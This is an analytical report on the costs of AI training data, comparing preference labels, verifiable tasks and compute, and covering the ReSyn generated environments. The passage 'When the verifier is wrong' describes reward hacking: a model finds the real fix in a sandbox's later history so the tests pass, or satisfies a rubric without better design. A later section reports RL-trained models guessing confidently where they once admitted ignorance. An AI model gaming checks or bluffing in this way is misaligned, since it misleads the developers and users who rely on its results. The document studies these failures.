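Investors expect the market for environments to grow. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that the company, which builds simulated companies with their own code, support tickets, emails and Slack conversations, had raised $40 million. But selling human preferences is still a good business. Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within eight months of starting to sell tests to companies, according to Lambert in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*.

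Computing power costs far more than preference labels or checkable tasks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026. Anthropic's $1 billion would be about 3% of that.

### The claim that human data costs more than computing

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, reach the opposite conclusion. They compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of data-labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox with the total computing cost of the final training runs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The labelling total was about 3.1 times the computing total.

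The revenue and computing figures don't cover the same things. Labelling companies' revenue includes sales of data for experiments, tests and abandoned projects, and sales to customers who trained none of these models. It leaves out data that developers produce with their own staff. The computing figure counts only what Zhu and Kang call the marginal cost, which leaves out experiments and failed runs. OpenAI alone spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, TechSpot reports, about nine times the $870 million that Zhu and Kang cite as Scale AI's revenue. That spending includes salaries as well as computing, but it shows that a count of final runs can leave out a lot.

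Even the revenue figures are uncertain. Kourabi and Patel put Scale AI's 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion, over 60% higher than the figure above. Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. The labelling growth rate can't be right for the whole industry, because if vendors earned $2 billion in 2024, they would have earned only $23 million in 2023, not much more than Meta may have spent on Llama 2's post-training. Zhu and Kang say most of the growth came from Mercor, which had almost no revenue at first.

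Their two examples compare data and computing for single models.

| Model | Examples | Data at $100 each | Computing | Ratio | Price at which data and computing cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | 28 | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | 167 | $0.60 |

The $100 is an assumed price for a person to produce each example, not what either developer paid. Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more at $10 per example. But much training data costs less than that to obtain. DeepSeek took R1-Zero's mathematics problems from past competitions, whose organisers had already paid to have them written.

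InstructGPT fits their narrower claim that human data can cost more than the computing for a single fine-tuning run. Its rankings would cost at least $166,000 at Lambert's prices, while its fine-tuning would take roughly $25,000 of computing on A100 processors, at $2 an hour and 40% of their maximum speed. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that leading developers spend more on human data than on computing.

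### A price per judgement or a price per task

A human comparison covers two answers, while a verifier can grade any number of attempts, but the verifier isn't always cheaper. The table uses a $1,000 task and Erdil and colleagues' assumption of 64 attempts in each of five runs.

| Source of the reward | Human work | Attempts it covers | Human cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison, used directly in DPO | $5 to $20 | 2 | $2.50 to $10 |
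| Human comparison, used through a reward model as at Google DeepMind | $5 to $20 | 32 | $0.16 to $0.63 |
| Task with a verifier | $1,000 | 320 | $3.13 |

At these prices, a dollar of human work covers more attempts with a reward model than with a verifier. The attempts aren't equivalent, because an agent may work for hours on a $1,000 task, whereas a chatbot writes a paragraph. Still, the table shows that dropping the reward model doesn't by itself save money on human work.

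The verifier's advantage appears as training continues. A sound test is as reliable on the ten-thousandth attempt as on the first, so ten times as many attempts require only more computing. A reward model can also score more attempts cheaply, but its labels become outdated as the policy changes, and the developer must buy new ones. Meta, for example, collected preference labels for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

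Tasks also lose value, but for a different reason. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, because the model has little left to learn from it. A better model therefore needs harder tasks, which usually take more skilled people to write. But tasks can be reused in more ways than old comparisons of two bad answers. A task that is too easy for one developer's best model can still train a smaller one, and a task that is too hard today may become useful after more training.

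### When the verifier is wrong

These savings depend on the verifier grading correctly. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment. In one kind of programming task, the sandbox contains the project's later history, so the model can look up the real fix instead of working it out. The tests still pass, so training makes the model more likely to look up the answer. Closing such loopholes usually takes many rounds of testing.

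Even rare mistakes matter when a task is hard. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct attempt and also accepts a wrong one with probability f. If the model's true pass rate is p, the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is

f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

With f at 1% and the pass rate p at 50%, only 1% of the rewards go to wrong attempts. When p is 2%, around the minimum that buyers ask for, that share is 33%. GRPO makes this worse by giving rare successes extra weight. The model also learns from the mistakes it is rewarded for, so f can rise during training.

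Some verifiers are accurate but check only part of the job. Unit tests show that code works on certain inputs, but not whether another programmer could maintain it. Training on tests alone therefore doesn't reward better design. Rewarding it requires paying for code review or a rubric, and the model may learn to satisfy the rubric without improving the design.

### Models that stop saying "I don't know"

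Training with a verifier can have side effects that the score doesn't show, even when the verifier is correct. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should count these among the drawbacks of such training. One is that the model tends to answer every question. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model had more than a 50% chance of being right.

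The comparison uses factual questions. The accuracy column covers only questions that all the compared models of that size answered. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Model | Questions not answered | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained to follow instructions | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.59 |
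| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's texts | 76 | 17.5% | 0.64 |
| 32B model trained with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.32 |

The 32-billion-parameter models answered thousands more questions than the original model, but were no more accurate on the questions that it had also answered. A user who relied on the original model to admit ignorance would get many more confident mistakes from the new ones. Verifiable rewards can't be the only cause, because a model trained only to imitate R1's texts changed just as much. R1 was more accurate and better calibrated than V3, though its training also included human-edited examples and preference rewards. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that training with verifiers doesn't have to cause these side effects, and that other kinds of training can cause them too.

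They also warn that developers can spend money on improvements that aren't real. In their standardised test on AIME 2024, a small model called Open-RS3 scored 30.9%, compared with a published 46.7%. Five of the other six models in the comparison also scored below their published results, by 1.3 to 7.9 points, and one scored slightly above. Because the exam has only 30 questions, the random seed and sampling settings alone can change a result by 3 to 5 points. A fair comparison needs repeated runs, the same number of attempts for each model, and questions that weren't in any model's training data, all of which add to the computing bill.

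### Letting a model build the environments

If writing tasks is the expensive part, a language model could write them. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) tested this, starting with about 100 keywords such as "graph coloring" and "date calculation". For each keyword, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote eight small programs. Each program generates puzzles of adjustable difficulty, turns them into questions and checks the answers.

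One program generates grids of numbers, and the task is to find the path with the smallest sum from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. In a grid with the rows 2 7 3 1, 5 1 8 4, 3 6 2 9 and 1 4 7 2, always stepping to the smaller number gives a sum of 25, while going down the left side and then along the bottom gives 24. The verifier finds the minimum with a standard algorithm, so nobody has to write an answer key, and the program can generate as many grids as a developer wants.

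Claude also reviewed the programs and revised those that failed. The researchers then removed environments where harder settings didn't lower Claude's success rate. Of roughly 800 environments, 418 remained. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 400 steps on 16,000 puzzles from these. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard is a more difficult successor.

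| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 14.0% |

The model improved at mathematics without training on ordinary mathematics problems. Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. When the researchers put three worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model's score on BIG-Bench Hard rose to 70.4%, against 73.2% for the trained model, narrowing the gap from 9.3 points to 2.8. Always giving the most common answer scores 13.1% on the harder version. The researchers also got some of the keywords by showing a model sample problems from BIG-Bench Hard, so the puzzles may resemble that test more than they would a new one.

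He and colleagues then varied how they produced the rewards. When Claude solved the puzzles by reasoning in words and its answers served as the answer key, the trained model scored 68.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. When Claude wrote code to compute the answers, the trained model scored 74.9%, almost the same as with verifiers. Most of the benefit therefore came from running code rather than relying on Claude's reasoning in words. On the harder test, all three methods did about equally well.

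Variety seems to matter as well. With the total held at 16,000 puzzles, 400 environments led to a score of 75.2%, compared with 69.9% for 100 and 71.2% for 25. Because 100 environments led to a lower score than 25, the experiment doesn't show how much each extra environment adds to the score. But it gives some support to Erdil and colleagues' warning that many versions of the same task are a poor substitute for different tasks.

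ReSyn needs almost no new human work per puzzle, and its verifiers can be reused like any others. It works because the rules of a puzzle fit into a short program. The researchers left out topics that simple rules can't check, and realistic office tasks often depend on facts that no rule contains, such as which customer complaint is urgent. Automatic generation also makes quality a problem again. One researcher at an AI lab told Barber and Denain that many AI-written copies of websites are too buggy to be useful for training.
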